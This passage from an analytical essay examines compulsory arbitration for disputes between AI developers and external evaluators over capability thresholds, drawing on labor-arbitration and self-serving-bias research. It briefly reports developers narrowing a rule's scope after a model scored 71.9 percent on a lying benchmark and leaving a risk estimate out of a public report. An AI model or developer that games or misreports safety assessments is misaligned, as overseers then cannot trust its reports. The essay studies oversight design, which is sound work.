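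Making a text legally binding helps only if that text contains the detailed commitments. According to Gallagher, Anthropic published a separate, much thinner document to satisfy SB 53 shortly before the law took effect, and left its more detailed policy voluntary. An arbitrator enforcing the law might therefore have few detailed commitments to interpret.

### When applying a threshold means setting it

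A supporter of compulsory arbitration can reply that the line between setting a threshold and applying it is not so clear. If the text is vague enough, whoever applies it has to decide where the threshold is.

The texts are often vague. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The totals ran from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Thresholds often depended on words like "severe" or "acceptable", with no measurable conditions. A company that adopted its competitors' best practice on each criterion would have reached 51 percent overall, but only 28 percent on analyzing and evaluating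 risk, the part that includes thresholds. So the companies could not fix this part just by copying one another. The scores involve judgment, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge, and companies have revised their frameworks since, but the general finding matches the disputes of 2026.

OpenAI's biology threshold illustrates the reply. A model is High if it gives novices "meaningful" help with a known threat. In a hypothetical trial, novices complete 4 of 10 laboratory tasks without the model and 6 with it. The developer and the evaluator could both accept those numbers and still disagree about whether two extra tasks are meaningful, and neither the trial nor the framework contains the answer. An arbitrator who rules that two are enough sets a standard that the framework did not contain, much as an interest arbitrator does.

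This is a good reply, but applying a threshold isn't always interest arbitration. Labor arbitrators have long decided whether an employer had "just cause" to fire someone, and they do it by reading a contract and giving reasons, even though the phrase is imprecise. How much an arbitrator is legislating depends on how much the text leaves open. "Meaningful" leaves a great deal open, more than Anthropic's definition of "double" does.

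A numerical limit can still leave room for dispute about when it applies. Gallagher describes a rule in xAI's framework that barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. The rule limited behavior rather than ability, but it was clearly measurable. A week after publishing it, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9 percent. xAI said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding, so the dispute became about the rule's scope rather than the number.

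If a ruling on a vague threshold in effect sets the threshold, it would be better to settle the number before the tests, because once the results are in, both sides know which answer helps them. Before then, the developer and the evaluator can bargain over how many extra tasks count as meaningful, and an arbitrator can choose the number if they can't agree.

### An evaluator cannot strike

Even a threshold dispute over terms has no equivalent of the strike or lockout that labor arbitration replaces. Workers lose wages and the employer loses output whichever side stops the work, so both have a reason to accept a substitute. As Leadbetter describes Pennsylvania's laws, the legislature gave prison guards and court employees, like the police, arbitration in place of the strike because it considered their work too important to interrupt. Most other public employees got a limited right to strike,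 and arbitration only if both sides wanted it.

An evaluator has nothing comparable to withhold. If it stops work, the developer loses a reviewer but can still train and sell the model. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer make the "ultimate determination" on whether a risk assessment is adequate and what to do next. The policy requires a full external review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research, but Anthropic decides whether the model has crossed it. If the company decides it hasn't, that clause doesn't require it to let anyone check, although the trust can still request a review.

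An evaluator does have some influence, because a company that wants a credible review needs a reviewer whom people believe. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February report, the company could have vetoed publication. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic had the same power over that review, which covered another part of the August report. Anthropic did not use its veto in either case, and Jurkovic and colleagues expected different terms in future. For the November reviews, METR described a right to redact rather than a veto. This change improves an evaluator's position on what it may publish, but it gives METR no way to delay a model.

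### What would bring a developer to the table?

The current fines probably wouldn't persuade developers to accept arbitration. SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which Gallagher compares with OpenAI's valuation of $730 billion. Legal uncertainty might be a slightly stronger incentive. Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a developer violating its own framework, and a cautious developer might prefer a binding answer before a release to an investigation after it.

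A legislature could also require that a disputed model be treated as having crossed the threshold until an arbitrator ruled. The developer would then lose money every week and would want a quick hearing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives an idea of the stakes. After the Hugging Face break-in and the first signs that its Astra model might be Critical, OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold. It estimated that its new monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing cost of the monitored activity.

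Such a rule would give the evaluator a power similar to a strike, but the evaluator would lose nothing by using it. Workers lose pay when they strike, which discourages them from doing so over minor issues. An evaluator could object on weak evidence and leave the developer to bear the delay, so the law would need to penalize weak petitions or screen them out.

High stakes can also make a developer less willing to admit that its model has crossed a threshold. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic's earlier policy included a commitment to pause development. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design that policy, as saying it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under that pressure. The company dropped the commitment in February 2026,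 partly because its competitors had not made a similar one.

Competition may be the best reason for a developer to accept compulsory arbitration. A company that alone agreed to arbitration would risk delays that its rivals avoided, but a law could impose the same risk on all of them. Anthropic's policy already recommends that third parties oversee every frontier developer and judge whether their safety arguments are adequate. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI wanted SB 53 to go further, although it had lobbied against the bill a year earlier. An expert told the magazine that stricter rules might also protect OpenAI's lead by hindering its competitors. A developer with that motive might support compulsory arbitration but would also have a strong interest in who writes the thresholds.

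## Do both sides read the same evidence in their own favor, and does arbitration correct it?

In August METR and Anthropic worked from many of the same figures, yet METR thought the company's public account of them was too reassuring. Such disagreements can arise without anyone lying, because people tend to think that whatever favors their own side is fair or true. This is called self-serving bias, and it is harder to detect than a bluff because people believe their own biased judgments.

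In a well-known study published in 1954, students from Princeton and Dartmouth watched the same film of a rough football game between their colleges and noted the infractions. Princeton students saw the Dartmouth team commit more than twice as many as their own, while Dartmouth students saw about the same number on each side (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992, *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*).

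If a developer and an evaluator each read the evidence in their own favor, they could deadlock even when a neutral reader would find it fairly clear, and each would go to arbitration expecting to win. Most of the research on whether this bias causes deadlocks comes from mock negotiations among students.

### One case file, two readers

Autor (2006), in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, describes a mock lawsuit that Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and their colleagues used in several experiments. One participant plays a motorcyclist suing for $100,000, and the other plays the car driver being sued. Both read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case, and each knows the other has the same file. Each then privately writes down what they consider a fair settlement and guesses what a judge awarded after reading the same material, with a small bonus for a close guess.

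The pair has 30 minutes to settle. Every five minutes without a deal costs each side $5,000 in imaginary legal fees, which reduce the participants' real earnings. If they don't reach a deal, the judge's award of $30,560 applies. Since delay only loses them money, two people with the same expectations should settle almost at once.

Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff report in *Creating Convergence* (1997) that the plaintiffs' guesses in these experiments averaged almost twice the defendants'. Loewenstein and his colleagues published the first of the experiments, with undergraduates and law students, in 1993. The further apart a plaintiff's and defendant's guesses were, the less likely the pair was to settle.

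That correlation could also arise because stubborn people both make favorable guesses and refuse to compromise. *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995) tested this by changing when participants learned their role. Some learned it before reading the file, as usual. Others read the file and made their guesses first, then learned their role just before negotiating. Among pairs who knew their roles while reading, 28 percent failed to settle, compared with 6 percent of pairs who learned them afterward. Stubbornness cannot explain the difference, because chance decided who learned their role early.

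Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated this experiment on computers, under tighter control. Again fewer pairs settled when they knew their roles from the start, but the effect was substantially smaller. A Bayesian analysis combining the new data with the old even gave most of the credibility to the hypothesis of no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner attribute the Bayesian result to the smaller effect size and consider their replication a success, which seems a little generous. The direction of the effect has held up, but the jump from 6 to 28 percent is probably too large to expect elsewhere.

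### Does more information make it worse?

Outside the laboratory, Babcock, Loewenstein and Xianghong Wang studied teachers' pay in Pennsylvania, where negotiators compare salaries with those in similar districts. They wrote to the state's school board presidents and union leaders to ask which nearby districts were comparable to their own. According to Scientific American's *A Fun DIY Science Goodie*, the board presidents consistently listed towns with low salaries, while the union leaders listed towns with high ones. A strike was much more likely where the two lists had little in common.

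Unlike the participants in the mock lawsuit, these were experienced people with real money at stake. But Autor points out that their answers may have been strategic, since a union leader has good reason not to tell a stranger that a low-paying neighboring town is a fair comparison. A third factor, such as a history of bad relations, could also have caused both the mismatched lists and the strikes.

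METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress likewise depended heavily on the choice of baseline and scale. A partisan could sincerely choose the method that gives the more convenient answer, as a union leader does when choosing a town for comparison.

Thompson and Loewenstein came close to testing whether more evidence brings the two sides together. In their first experiment, 21 pairs of business students negotiated a wage, with a costly strike if they failed to agree. Those playing the union thought $10.61 an hour was fair, and those playing management thought $10.46 was. The gap was only 15 cents, but pairs with wider gaps had longer strikes, by about 1.4 days for every additional 10 cents.

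They then had 180 people bargain in pairs over a teacher's salary between $24,000 and $26,000. Some pairs knew only what each outcome was worth to both sides. Others also received a sheet of background facts, some sympathetic to the teachers (larger classes, fewer student assistants) and some to the school board (tuition payments, more flexible schedules). Another 28 readers had judged the sheet neutral overall. Teachers who had the sheet thought a fair salary was $25,273 on average, compared with $25,122 for teachers without it. The sheet did not significantly change what the board's side thought was fair. Of the pairs with the sheet, 22 percent settled on the obvious midpoint of $25,000, compared with 43 percent of the pairs without it.

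The balanced information widened the gap, but the effect was clear on only one side, and the sheet did not directly make strikes longer or more common. A list of grievances is also complex in a different way from a set of benchmark scores. Still, a risk report contains far more facts than one sheet, and many need interpretation, so each side has plenty to choose from.

The right remedy depends on how people use the extra facts. Thompson and Loewenstein found that negotiators remembered about 4.2 facts in favor of their own side and 3.5 in favor of the other, but rated both kinds as equally important. If selective memory is the problem, a shared written record should help. Hippel and Hoeppner found instead that the way participants weighed the legal arguments accounted for the whole effect of knowing their role. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, likewise attribute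 the bias to selective evaluation of information. A shared record would help less with that, because both sides could remember the same facts and still disagree about which ones matter.

Talking seems to help somewhat. When Thompson and Loewenstein asked the two sides of a negotiation what salary would be fair, their answers were $355 apart on average if they were asked beforehand and $170 apart if they were asked only afterward. A law on threshold disputes could therefore reasonably require a developer and an evaluator to meet and go through the evidence before either can petition for arbitration.

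### What happens when an arbitrator is waiting?

Margaret Neale and Max Bazerman asked participants in a bargaining experiment how likely an arbitrator was to choose their final offer over the other side's. The average answer was 68 percent (Bazerman and Farber, 1987, *Divergent Expectations as a Cause of Disagreement in Bargaining*). The arbitrator has to choose one of the two offers, so the average chance can only be 50 percent.

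Bazerman and Farber use a simple model to show how such optimism can prevent a settlement. Let E<sub>u</sub> be the raise that the union expects from the arbitrator and E<sub>m</sub> the raise that the employer expects. Let C<sub>u</sub> and C<sub>m</sub> be what going to arbitration costs each of them, measured in points of pay. The union will accept any raise above E<sub>u</sub> − C<sub>u</sub>, and the employer will pay any raise below E<sub>m</sub> + C<sub>m</sub>. The range of deals that both prefer to arbitration, called the contract zone, has this width:

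(C<sub>u</sub> + C<sub>m</sub>) − (E<sub>u</sub> − E<sub>m</sub>)

Suppose a union and an employer are negotiating a raise, and arbitration would cost each side the equivalent of half a percentage point. If both expect an award of 3.2 percent, both would accept any raise between 2.7 and 3.7 percent. If the union expects 4 percent and the employer expects 2.6, the union will not go below 3.5 and the employer will not go above 3.1. No raise is then acceptable to both, even though arbitration would cost them as much as before.

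Bazerman and Farber doubted that optimism was the main reason for deadlocks. The studies they relied on showed more settlements under final-offer arbitration than under conventional arbitration. If optimism causes most deadlocks and is equally strong under both forms, the contract zone for parties with identical expectations should be wider under final-offer arbitration, leaving more room to absorb the optimism. They calculated that it was narrower. In a typical case, it was about 0.7 points of pay wide, compared with 1.8 points under conventional arbitration. They concluded that optimism alone could not explain why negotiations fail. They thought negotiators might also hold back because an arbitrator could hear about their concessions and use them as a starting point.

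The test depends on its premise about settlement rates, for which the evidence is mixed, according to an overview from IZA World of Labor. It also assumes that optimism does the same damage under both sets of rules. The economist David Dickinson showed why it might not in *The Chilling Effect of Optimism* (2006). He calculated that optimistic parties make final offers further apart, especially if they are naive about their optimism. His laboratory experiments confirmed this, and the optimistic parties also ended up in more disputes.

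The made-up police dispute, in which the city offers 2 percent and the union asks for 5, shows why. Suppose the union believes the arbitrator favors about 4 percent, while the city believes the arbitrator favors 2.5. The union then sees its own offer as one point away and the city's as two points away. The city sees its own offer as half a point away and the union's as 2.5 points away. Both expect to win, so neither sees a reason to moderate its offer. The pressure toward the middle works only on parties who know roughly where the middle is.

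Optimism also grows when awards are hard to predict. In Dickinson's experiment in *The Effects of Beliefs versus Risk Preferences on Bargaining Outcomes*, 63 pairs of buyers and sellers bargained over small sums for 15 rounds. Buyers wanted a low number and sellers a high one. In some rounds, a computer acting as arbitrator drew a random award around an average of 500. All the participants had seen 100 sample awards and could earn $2 for a good guess at the average. When the awards varied little, buyers guessed 483 and sellers 518. When the awards were four times as spread out, they guessed 467 and 537, which doubled the gap.

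These participants had no case file or arguments to misread or forget, yet they were still optimistic about something close to a lottery. Pairs with more optimistic guesses deadlocked more often, while their attitude to risk made no clear difference. Dickinson concluded that a predictable arbitrator would produce more settlements, contrary to an older theory that uncertainty leads cautious parties to settle. The evidence is partly indirect, since deadlocks were only slightly more common with the unpredictable arbitrator (61 percent of rounds) than with the predictable one (58 percent).

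If Dickinson is right, arbitration over capability thresholds would start badly because there would be no past awards to guide either side's expectations. Police unions and cities in New Jersey can read decades of awards, while both sides in the first AI case could imagine whatever award they liked. Published awards with reasons would gradually help, but Dickinson (2003), in *Expectations and Comparative Arbitration Institutions*, found that extra information did not completely remove the two sides' optimism about the award. He also tested a new procedure that in theory should have drawn their offers together, but it produced more disputes than any other procedure he tested.

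A binding award ends the dispute, and the arbitrator has no side to favor, which is an advantage over letting the developer decide. But the arbitrator may still not reason carefully. Franck, van Aaken and colleagues found in *Inside the Arbitrator's Mind* that international arbitrators often decide by intuition. The loser also learns little from an award. Babcock and colleagues think people would need many bad results before they blamed their own judgment instead of the judge's. A developer might go through only two or three arbitrations in a decade, and could blame the arbitrator each time.

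Loewenstein told Scientific American that strong bias makes people willing to let a neutral third party decide, because each side is certain that the third party will agree with it. A developer and an evaluator who are both sure of their reading might accept arbitration in advance for the same reason, but that wouldn't make them any happier with the result.

### Honest bias and deliberate overstatement

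Participants in the mock lawsuit had no reason to exaggerate, because their guesses were private and they were paid for accuracy. Parties to real disputes often do have a reason. A developer can publicly argue that a model hasn't crossed a threshold while privately thinking that it probably has, and an evaluator can present a weak result as a strong one to get attention. Outsiders can't tell such exaggeration from honest bias, but the two require different remedies.

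When Babcock and colleagues told participants about honest bias, neither the size of the bias nor the rate of settlement changed. Participants expected their opponents to be biased but considered themselves immune. Having people write an essay from the other side's point of view did not help either, according to Scientific American.

Another exercise worked much better. In their 1997 study, Babcock and colleagues used the motorcycle case with 49 pairs of MBA students from Chicago and Pennsylvania, whose results counted toward their grades. In 23 pairs, both sides first read that disputants often overlook the weaknesses in their own case, and then had to list the weaknesses in theirs. The lists stayed private.

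| | No exercise (26 pairs) | Listed own weaknesses (23 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Failed to settle | 35% | 4% |
| Average gap between the two guesses of the award | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Average legal costs | $27,308 | $13,478 |

The percentages are based on only nine failures in one group and one in the other. The instructions also told plaintiffs that awards are often lower than they expect, and defendants that awards are often higher, which may have brought their guesses closer together. But a warning alone had no effect in the earlier research, so the listing probably made the difference. Listing also takes little effort. An arbitration law could require the people who sign a risk assessment, and the evaluators who dispute it, to write down the best reasons why they might be wrong.

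Listing the weaknesses of one's own case would not reduce deliberate overstatement, because someone who is bluffing already knows them. It might also stop correcting honest bias if the arbitrator could read the lists. Babcock and colleagues note that nobody could gain from manipulating a list that neither the opponent nor the judge would see. Lawyers drafting a list for an arbitrator would probably include only harmless weaknesses.

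Overstatement calls for inspection and penalties. Anthropic in effect listed the main weakness in its own case in the private version of its August risk report, but left it out of the public version. A rule requiring the public summary to give the company's best estimate and its range would have changed that, while more self-examination would not. Other choices are harder to classify. Anthropic counted a missing survey answer as a "no", which could have been carelessness, honest bias or neither, and only someone with access to the people involved could find out.

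The 1995 experiment also suggests reducing honest bias by having people judge the evidence before they know which side it helps. A developer's staff can't forget who employs them, but they can agree with an evaluator on the baseline, the scoring and the treatment of missing answers before anyone has seen the results. It is better to fix the threshold's number beforehand for the same reason. Both sides could also give some of the data to analysts who don't know which model produced it. This would leave less room for strategic choices too.

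### The evaluator's own bias

An evaluator has interests of its own in these disputes, and they can bias it for or against the developer. It needs the developer's cooperation, which is a reason to be lenient. Company auditors are in a similar position, and researchers have studied them for longer.

*Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (Bazerman, Loewenstein and Don Moore, 2002) describes an experiment in which 139 professional auditors judged several ambiguous sets of accounts. Half imagined that the company under audit had hired them, and the other half imagined that an outside party doing business with the company had hired them. Those who imagined working for the company were about 30 percent more likely to find that the accounts followed the rules. No client was paying any of them, so imagining the relationship was enough to shift their judgment.

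When one side pays the assessor, the result can be worse than honest bias. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, studied pollution audits in Gujarat, India, where factories chose and paid their own auditors. The auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when true levels were higher, which looks more like deliberate falsification than honest bias. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors by lot, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of the readings. Auditors in this group were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories then cut their pollution. Because the researchers made these changes together, it is hard to know which mattered most.

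METR's arrangements with Anthropic have some of the features that caused trouble in Gujarat, since Anthropic invited its own reviewer and had a say in what METR could publish. METR published its disagreement anyway, but other evaluators might not, particularly those that depend on a developer for most of their income. Paying evaluators from a central fund and assigning them by lot would reduce the pressure on evaluators, whether or not an arbitrator comes in later.

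An evaluator can also be too ready to find danger. People who join an organization that looks for dangerous abilities presumably think such abilities are likely, and expectations can affect the evidence itself. Autor describes an experiment by Kassin, Goldstein and Savitsky in which participants playing detectives questioned suspects about a mock theft. Some expected 80 percent of suspects to be guilty and others 20 percent. The expectation substantially affected whom the detectives believed afterward. It may also have affected outsiders who listened to recordings of four interviews. They judged 40 percent of the suspects guilty when the detective had expected guilt and 30 percent when the detective had expected innocence, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance.

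Someone testing a model has at least as much influence over the result as a detective has over an interview. If the model fails a task, the tester can rewrite the prompt, add tools and try again. A tester who expects danger may keep trying until something works, while one who expects safety may stop after the first failure. Persistence is partly justified for capability thresholds, because they concern what the model can do when someone makes a serious effort. The two sides should still agree beforehand on how much effort to make and how many successes are enough. In the 2026 dispute, METR's team had not expected to find much acceleration at Anthropic, which is a modest reason to think its expectations did not produce the finding.

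### Do AI companies behave like students in a laboratory?

Experience does not seem to remove the bias. Babcock and colleagues cite evidence that seasoned negotiators of teachers' contracts and experienced trial lawyers may have it too. Stark and Milyavsky write that earlier research found both lawyers and law students prone to overconfidence and self-serving judgments when they represent a client. The professional auditors also showed the bias. So a developer cannot dismiss these findings because its staff are experts.

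The effect may be larger or smaller in a real dispute between a developer and an evaluator. The students met once, for half an hour, over a stranger's accident. Babcock and colleagues acknowledge that real parties may care about precedent or act through agents, and that they had no data on how this would change the results. A developer and an evaluator also expect to work together again, and each loses credibility if it defends a position that later turns out to be wrong. On the other hand, a developer may have billions of dollars at stake in a release, and no experiment with bonuses of a dollar or two can show how such stakes affect people's judgment.

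We also don't know whether large organizations correct this bias. Disagreement among staff could correct it, and Anthropic's employees did disagree about how much of the speed-up came from AI. But a company can also filter out inconvenient views before it writes its report. The mock lawsuits had one person on each side, so we can't use them to judge which is more common.

Participants in the lawsuit and salary experiments judged what was fair or what a judge would award. Those questions leave much more room for wishful thinking than whether a model broke into a simulated network. The bias is probably strongest when a threshold depends on words like "meaningful", or when an estimate, such as one of the pace of AI research, requires a long chain of assumptions.

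Developers sometimes rule against their own apparent interest. OpenAI declared that GPT-6 Astra had reached its Critical level, even though this meant delays and restrictions. However, a company may also gain some prestige from announcing that its model is dangerously capable. In the best-documented dispute, self-serving bias seems to have had little effect on the numbers, since Anthropic's private estimate was very close to METR's.

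## How do arbitrators decide, and do parties still settle?

Whether two parties settle depends on what each expects from the arbitrator. Self-serving bias makes those expectations too optimistic, but unbiased parties can deadlock too. How often they do depends partly on how arbitrators reach their awards. Economists have studied this mostly in police pay disputes because, as Ashenfelter and Bloom point out in *Models of Arbitrator Behavior* (1983), the awards are public and each is a single number.

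### Two formulas for an award

In the standard account, an arbitrator studies the evidence and forms a private view of the right outcome, which Farber and Bazerman (1984) call the "appropriate award" in *The General Basis of Arbitrator Behavior*. How the arbitrator uses this view depends on the form of arbitration.

In conventional arbitration, the award is a weighted average of the arbitrator's view and the two offers:

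award = g × view + (1 − g) × [d × employer's offer + (1 − d) × union's offer]

Here g is the weight on the arbitrator's own view, and d divides the remaining weight between the offers. An arbitrator with g = 1 ignores the offers, and one with g = 0 and d = ½ splits the difference regardless of the facts. Farber and Bazerman derive this formula by assuming that arbitrators want to be hired again and so have a reason to stay close to both the facts and the offers. They also expect g to rise as the offers move apart, because an arbitrator can learn what both sides could accept from offers that nearly meet, but very little from extreme ones.

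In the made-up police dispute, the city offers 2 percent, the union asks for 5 and the arbitrator favors 3.2. With g = 0.7 and equal weight on the offers, the award is 3.29 percent. If the union asks for 8 percent and g stays the same, the award rises to 3.74 percent, so the union gains by exaggerating. But if the wider gap leads the arbitrator to raise g to 0.9, the award is 3.38 percent, only 0.09 percentage points more than when the union asked for 5.

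In final-offer arbitration, the arbitrator picks the offer nearer to their own view, so the employer wins whenever that view lies below the midpoint of the two offers. Ashenfelter and Bloom note that this still holds if both offers influence the arbitrator equally, because the arbitrator's view then moves toward the midpoint but never crosses it.

### Why final offers stay apart

Brams and Merrill showed in *Equilibrium Strategies for Final-Offer Arbitration* (1983) that the two sides stop moderating their offers while still far apart. The economist Carl Stevens, who proposed final-offer arbitration in 1966, had expected them to keep moderating until they settled.

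Suppose both sides know how arbitrators' views are distributed but not what this arbitrator thinks. Both are risk-neutral, which means they care only about the average award. Let e be the employer's offer, u the union's, and m the midpoint between them. F(m) is the probability that the arbitrator's view lies below m, and f(m) is the density of views at that point. The expected award is:

e × F(m) + u × [1 − F(m)]

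If the union asks for slightly more, it gains that amount whenever it wins, which happens with probability 1 − F(m). But the midpoint also rises by half as much, so the union now loses some cases it would have won, and each of those costs it u − e. At the union's best offer, the gain and the loss balance:

1 − F(m) = ½ (u − e) f(m)

The employer faces the same choice in reverse, and its best offer satisfies:

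F(m) = ½ (u − e) f(m)

The right-hand sides are identical, so F(m) must equal 1 − F(m), and both must be one half. The midpoint therefore sits at the median of arbitrators' views, each side wins half the time, and the gap between the offers is 1/f(m). If the views follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, as in the case that Trainor works out in *Final-Offer Arbitration*, the density at the median is 1/(σ√(2π)). That gives:

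u − e = σ√(2π) ≈ 2.5σ

Each side's best offer is about 1.25 standard deviations from the median of arbitrators' views. If those views center on a raise of 3.5 percent with a standard deviation of 1.2 points, the city should offer 2 percent and the union should ask for 5, as they do in the made-up dispute. If the union asked for 4 percent instead, it would win about 66 percent of the time rather than half the time, but the average award would fall from 3.5 percent to 3.3. Asking for 6 percent would also lower the average, because the union would lose too often. If the standard deviation were twice as large, the best offers would be 0.5 and 6.5 percent.

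At the other extreme, when both sides know exactly what the arbitrator thinks, conventional and final-offer arbitration lead to the same outcome, an observation Ashenfelter and Bloom credit to the economist Vincent Crawford. Neither side will accept anything worse than the arbitrator's view, so they agree on it and save the fee. The parties are then only signing what the arbitrator would have ordered, though an outsider who saw arbitration disappear might conclude that bargaining was thriving.

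The formula also applies to a dispute about where to set a capability threshold. In the hypothetical dispute over automated AI research, the evaluator wants the threshold at 1.5 times the old pace and the developer wants it at double. Those are the equilibrium offers if arbitrators' views center on 1.75 with a standard deviation of 0.2. In the first few cases, with no past awards to go by, the standard deviation might be 0.4, and the equilibrium offers would then be 1.25 and 2.25.

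It fits a factual dispute badly. If the threshold is already fixed at 2 and the question is whether progress has doubled, the developer gains nothing by filing an estimate of 1.4 instead of 1.99, since either figure keeps it below the line. It would file the highest number under 2, the evaluator would file 2, and the arbitrator would in effect be answering yes or no. Final-offer arbitration would have no advantage there over simply asking the question. (Where several issues are in dispute and the arbitrator rules on each separately, every issue becomes its own contest of this kind, as *An Analysis of Dual-Issue Final-Offer Arbitration* (2015) explains.)

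### Do arbitrators split the difference?

Farber and Bazerman tested both formulas on working arbitrators. They mailed 25 invented wage disputes to 584 people, mostly members of the National Academy of Arbitrators, and 64 sent back usable answers. These respondents had handled an average of 29 interest arbitrations and 886 arbitrations of all kinds. For each dispute, they gave the raise they would award if free to choose, and then which party's offer they would pick if they had to choose one.

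In one of Farber and Bazerman's 25 hypothetical disputes, workers at a radio and broadcasting company earned $8.44 an hour. Similar workers in town earned $8.31, inflation was 11 percent and comparable contracts were granting raises of about 8 percent. The company offered a 1.4 percent raise and the union wanted 13.2 percent. Farber and Bazerman varied the facts and the offers independently, which never happens in real disputes, so they could tell which affected the awards.

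The facts mattered most, especially the raises in comparable contracts, and they mattered more when the offers were far apart. Awards were 2 to 2.5 points lower for companies in poor financial health than for those in fair health. The arbitrators also seemed to have nearly the same idea of the right raise under both sets of rules, although they gave the two answers one after the other and may have wanted to look consistent. Bazerman and Farber, in *Arbitrator Decision Making*, concluded from a similar analysis that the parties can manipulate an award somewhat through their offers, but less as the offers become more extreme.

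*Empirical Models of Arbitrator Behavior Under Conventional Arbitration*, by Bloom, found nearly the opposite. Conventional arbitrators tended to split the difference, with virtually no sign that they systematically consulted the facts. Bloom's disputes were also hypothetical, but he modeled them on actual New Jersey police cases, which may explain much of the conflict between the findings. Real parties place their offers on either side of the award they expect, so the midpoint already reflects the facts, and an arbitrator who reasons carefully from the evidence will often land near it. Farber and Bazerman's invented offers had no such connection to the facts.

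Whether an arbitrator splits the difference or weighs the evidence may not matter much if both sides can roughly predict the ruling, but it matters a great deal in an early case, when either side might file an extreme number. Farber and Bazerman's results suggest that an arbitrator would discount such a number, at least if the arbitrator knew the field well enough to recognize it as extreme.

The mailed disputes also show how much arbitrators differ. Arbitrators who read the same paragraph of facts made awards with a standard deviation of about 1.75 percentage points in the average dispute, and they all chose the same final offer in only two of the 25 disputes. They had spent their careers on wages and were reading a handful of figures. Specialists reading hundreds of pages about an AI model would presumably differ at least as much, so the choice of arbitrator could decide a close case.

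### Police awards in New Jersey

New Jersey's first arbitration law for police let researchers check the theory against real awards. From 1978, a union and a town that reached an impasse could agree to use conventional arbitration. If they couldn't agree, they got final-offer arbitration. The same panel of arbitrators handled both kinds of case. Ashenfelter and Bloom collected three years of awards.

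| | 1978 | 1979 | 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average employer offer, final-offer cases | 5.0% | 6.5% | 5.7% |
| Average union offer, final-offer cases | 7.1% | 8.3% | 8.5% |
| Average award in conventional cases | 6.6% | 8.6% | 8.3% |
| Final-offer cases won by the union | 68% | 65% | 73% |
| Negotiations that went to arbitration | 49% | 34% | 30% |

Unions won more often than employers, so some people suspected the arbitrators of favoring them. Ashenfelter and Bloom tested this by using the conventional awards to estimate what arbitrators thought was fair. They then calculated how often employers should have won the final-offer cases if arbitrators picked the nearer offer, and the result was about the same as the actual rate. Unions won more because their offers were closer to what arbitrators favored. In 1980 the average union offer was within about a quarter of a point of the arbitrators'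 average view, while the average employer offer was more than two and a half points below it.

The evidence has some weaknesses. There were only 20 to 47 conventional cases a year. In the 1978 data, unions that asked for more appeared to win more often, which contradicts the theory. Ashenfelter and Bloom attribute this to confusion in the law's first year over whether a cap on town budgets also limited police pay. The effect of a town's debts and taxes on awards also changed from year to year, which made past awards a less reliable guide to future ones.

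Real offers were also closer together than the theory predicts. Ashenfelter and Bloom's estimates of σ from the final-offer cases run from 1.5 to 2.7 points, so risk-neutral parties should have been 3.7 to 6.8 points apart. The actual average gap was between 1.8 and 2.8 points. The parties may have faced less uncertainty because they knew things about their town and their arbitrator that the researchers didn't. They may also have feared losing. Ashenfelter and Bloom think the unions were more averse to risk than the employers and accepted somewhat lower raises in return for better odds of winning.

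Kong, Silveira and Tang, in *Risk and Information in Dispute Resolution*, studied New Jersey's arbitration awards through 2000, including those made after conventional arbitration became the default in 1996. They estimated how the parties in those later cases would have behaved under final-offer rules. Conventional arbitration more than doubled the gap between the offers, as its critics would expect, and the arbitrator learned less than half as much about the case from them. Even so, its awards came closer to the raise that best served the public under the state's criteria, because the arbitrator's freedom to choose any figure more than made up for the poorer information. The comparison relies on simulated behavior, but it is the most direct evidence on which form produces better awards, as opposed to more settlements. It favors conventional arbitration for disputes over numerical thresholds.

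Both New Jersey studies show why nobody should judge an arbitrator in AI disputes by how often each side wins. If evaluators won 70 percent of final-offer cases, developers would complain of bias, but the evaluators might have won because they filed cautious offers. A nonprofit evaluator with only one reputation to lose could easily be as cautious as the police unions. According to Kong and colleagues, caution increased the unions' expected raises but still left them worse off than a party that didn't mind risk, because they had to live with it.

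A developer would probably also have better advocates. Ashenfelter and Dahl, in *Strategic Bargaining Behavior, Self-Serving Biases, and the Role of Expert Agents*, studied 18 years of New Jersey's final-offer system and found that parties framed their offers less successfully on their own than with expert help. Over time both sides hired experts, and in the system's last three years each side had one in 84 percent of cases. An evaluator that couldn't afford lawyers might need public funding to hire them.

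### Which form produces more settlements?

Towns and unions that use different arbitration rules also differ in other ways, so economists have compared conventional and final-offer arbitration in the laboratory. Ashenfelter, Currie and colleagues (*An Experimental Comparison of Dispute Rates in Alternative Arbitration Systems*, 1990) had people bargain under several systems and drew the arbitrator's "fair" awards from the same distribution in each. Impasses were at least as common under final-offer arbitration as under conventional arbitration, contrary to what Stevens had hoped. In the closest comparison, the difference was 10 percentage points.

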